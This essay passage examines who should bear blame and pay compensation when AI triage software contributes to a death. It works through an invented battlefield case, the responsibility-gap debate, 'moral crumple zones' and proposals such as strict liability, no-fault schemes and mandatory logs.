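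The agency also reports 36% fewer deaths than in the same period a year earlier. That comparison can't show that the new system caused the fall, and outsiders can't easily check it. *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas* (2026) describes a public hearing in July where prosecutors said they had no access to the number of patients who died waiting for a bed. A state legislator complained that officials had presented no tests of the system's safety. A doctor who allocates beds said that he and his colleagues had received too little training and had no part in the design. The state health council had proposed starting in regions with less demand. Before the hearing, the city of Juiz de Fora had already sued the state, alleging that the state had switched systems without properly transferring the data (*Sistema SUSFácil gera embate entre Prefeitura de Juiz de Fora e Estado*,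 2026).

### Eight choices behind an invented death

Suppose a shell fragment hits a local woman in the abdomen, and soldiers carry her to an army aid station. The triage program there was trained on soldiers' records, and nobody has tested it on local civilians. It marks her as able to wait. The medic, who has been awake for 26 hours and has four other casualties, taps "accept". The woman dies of internal bleeding 90 minutes later, although prompt surgery would have saved her.

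| Who | What they controlled | What they knew | What they could reasonably have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Training data | Few records came from civilians | Add civilian records, or withhold scores for civilians |
| Manufacturer | Testing | The tests covered only soldiers | Test the model on stored records of local patients |
| Regulator | Approval | The application covered only soldiers | Require an on-screen warning about other patients |
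| Defence ministry | Purchase | The tests covered only soldiers, and the army would treat civilians | Refuse to buy without results for civilians |
| Commander | Deployment order | The manual listed no civilian tests | Have medics sort mixed groups by hand |
| Chief medical officer | Staffing | The medic had not slept | Send a rested medic, if there was one |
| Interface designers | The screen | Tired users tend to accept what they see | Show "not tested on civilians" beside the rank |
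| Medic | The final tap | The rank, and what a quick look revealed | Examine her abdomen, using a minute that four others needed |

On these facts, the ministry deserves the most blame. It knew that the tests had left out civilians and that its medics would treat them, and it had months to act before anyone was wounded. The commander comes next, for ordering medics to use the program on everyone. Having sold the product for soldiers is a poor excuse for the manufacturer if it knew how armies work and left the warning off the screen. The chief medical officer is blameless if nobody else was available. The medic deserves little or no blame, because the program showed no sign of a problem and checking would have taken time from other patients.

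Small changes to the facts would alter this division of blame. If the manufacturer had hidden a failed test on civilians, much of the ministry's blame would move to the manufacturer. If the medic had felt a rigid abdomen and accepted the ranking anyway, the medic would be seriously at fault, but the ministry would be no less careless than before. Several people can each deserve a lot of blame, whereas compensation is a fixed sum, so whatever one party pays, the others don't have to.

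### Does a learning machine leave nobody to blame?

Some philosophers think that blaming anyone for a machine's error can be unjust. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the user by specifying in the operating manual what the machine will do. If a properly used candle burns down a house, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This division fails for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict its behaviour. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines and will therefore face a growing number of harms for which it can't fairly blame anyone.

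One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He rejects having an expert confirm each diagnosis, because the program is meant for places that have no expert. Triage apps for soldiers without a medic have the same problem. Matthias also excuses the programmer, who made the program err towards false alarms because a missed cancer is more dangerous. Triage developers cannot safely do the same, because a false alarm about one casualty makes another wait.

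Robert Sparrow took the argument further in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and that neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine could be held responsible when a weapon makes its own decisions, so using such weapons would be unethical. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025), which he co-wrote, argues that medical AI creates no such responsibility gap and divides responsibility as for any other complex technology. Designers are responsible for the AI's performance, the doctor and the hospital usually share responsibility for using it, and the treating doctor is responsible for acting on its output. That last responsibility is too much to place on a medic who cannot check the output.

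There is no responsibility gap in the hypothetical death. The model had stopped learning before the army bought it, and people could have foreseen that it might be wrong about people it had never been tested on, even if they couldn't predict the exact mistake. A gap is more plausible if a model passes thorough tests on civilians, retrains itself on field data and then gets worse. Even then, critics reply that whoever chose to deploy a machine that could change should answer for the risk.

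The reply is mostly right, but a correct decision to deploy can still lead to deaths. Suppose tired medics working alone wrongly make 12 of every 100 civilians who need urgent care wait. With a well-tested program they make eight wait, five of whom would have waited anyway, so the program helps seven people and harms three. Keeping it out of use would have been worse. NDU Press (2023) illustrates that possibility with a hypothetical battle in which Marines with survivable wounds die because their medic can't prioritise and treat them effectively.

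Whoever deployed the program in this example should not be punished for the three deaths, but the families still have a fair claim to money and an explanation. *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, notes that when nobody is accountable, people may struggle to get compensation, an apology or even an account of what happened. A state can provide all three without finding someone to blame.

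### Why the medic may get the blame anyway

A more practical worry is that people will blame whoever was nearest to the failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" is a person with limited control over a system who takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

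At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water. They had no direct reading of a crucial water level and inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems, but its report still contrasted human failures with equipment it described as good enough.

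Elish's more recent example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators then reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian, and that Uber's self-driving mode disabled the car's original automatic braking, which would probably have prevented the crash. Prosecutors never charged Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, since the investigators' final report found that she had been looking at her phone, but the report also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers.

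Certification can produce the same result. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. Triage software that a regulator accepts as advice to a medic puts the medic in a similar position. In the invented case, the program met its specification, so the tap is the only event that looks like a mistake.

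Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses while its screen showed that it had delivered no dose. The public learned of this nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer's software. Elish's cases are about American public opinion rather than legal liability, and a few well-known accidents can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly. But the cases suggest that an army should say little about a medic's conduct until it has examined the software.

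Medics may also blame themselves. *Bad, mad, and cooked* proposes assessing when people feel too responsible for technology that is only one part of a complex system. A medic who learns how the ministry bought the program may be better able to judge their own part in the death.

### What it takes for someone to be in control

In a 2018 paper, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for "meaningful human control". The first, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant facts and human reasons. The second is that its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

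The invented system fails the first condition because its ranking did not follow the woman's medical urgency. The medic can't meet the second because they did not know the program was untested on civilians, so their tap was not meaningful control. A ministry could meet the second condition by naming, before deployment, an official who has read the test results and signs for each group of patients on whom medics may use the program.

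Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) later divided the responsibility gap into four. They ask who is to blame, whether the people involved can explain their part to those affected, whether officials can account for the system to the public, and whether everyone knows their duties before anything goes wrong. Punishing the medic would address only the first of these, and badly. The woman's family would still not know why the program ranked her as it did, and the ministry could buy the next program in the same way.

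Another approach is to hold the whole organisation responsible. *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (Helkala, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) summarises Taylor Smith's proposal to treat responsibility for autonomous weapons as collective. The proposal is meant to solve the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that no one seems responsible. A defence ministry can apologise, pay compensation and rewrite its purchasing rules even after everyone who bought the program has changed jobs. However, individuals may use the institution to avoid blame. The ministry should therefore be responsible for the death as a whole, while each official remains responsible for his or her own choice.

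### Paying the family and preventing the next death

The proposals for dealing with such deaths do different jobs, and an army could adopt all of them.

| Proposal | For the victim's family | For the medic | For future safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the state | Payment without proof of carelessness | Less reason for the family to pursue the medic | A financial reason to test, if the buyer's budget pays |
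| No-fault compensation | Faster payment, probably smaller | No argument over whether the medic or the software erred | Little, unless the fund reports patterns |
| Separate safety investigation | An explanation, perhaps without witness statements | Freedom to admit mistakes | The most direct benefit |
| Mandatory logs | Evidence, if the family can see it | Protection for reasonable decisions, exposure for bad ones | A way to find repeated errors |

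**Strict liability** has a precedent in space law. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches an object into space must pay for damage it causes on the ground, even if no one was careless. The same rule also suits the wounded woman's case, because she had no say in the army's choice of software. But if the state had to pay only for errors involving software, it could avoid the cost by sorting civilians by hand, even where the software was better. It should be liable for wrong triage by either method.

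A **no-fault scheme** does this more simply. New Zealand compensates people for injuries caused by medical treatment without asking who was at fault, and in exchange bars most lawsuits for damages. Such a scheme could also help families who can't prove that prompt care would have saved their relative. If waiting cuts the chance of survival from 50% to 10%, prompt care would have saved 40 of every 90 people who die after waiting, but nobody can tell which 40. Paying all 90 families 44% of a full award would cost about the same as paying full awards to the right 40.

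Neither kind of payment requires anyone to find out what went wrong. Under international aviation rules, accident investigators' sole aim is to prevent further accidents, and the US Air Force runs a confidential safety inquiry alongside a separate one whose report it can publish. If triage inquiries offered similar confidentiality, an exhausted medic might admit to having stopped reading the rankings after midnight. Designers need to know this, but few medics would volunteer it at a disciplinary hearing. The confidentiality should cover what witnesses say, but not the logs or orders. Otherwise a commander who had set the software to rank prisoners last could hide the evidence in a confidential safety file.

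Both kinds of inquiry depend on records. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from a US government commission, says that investigators or a military tribunal should be able to re-create what happened from audit trails. It acknowledges that this will make systems more expensive, and calls for accountability for a system's recommendations as well as its decisions.

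Keeping records is not enough if outsiders can't read them. In Minas Gerais, Agência Minas promised that hospitals' requests would be traceable, yet prosecutors could not see how many patients had died waiting. The law should give independent investigators access to the records, with a way to protect military secrets.

What is logged also affects who gets the blame. If the record begins when the medic opens the app, it will show the second at which the medic tapped the screen but nothing about how the system was purchased. The file on each death should therefore include the test results, the terms of approval, the deployment order and how long the medic had been awake.
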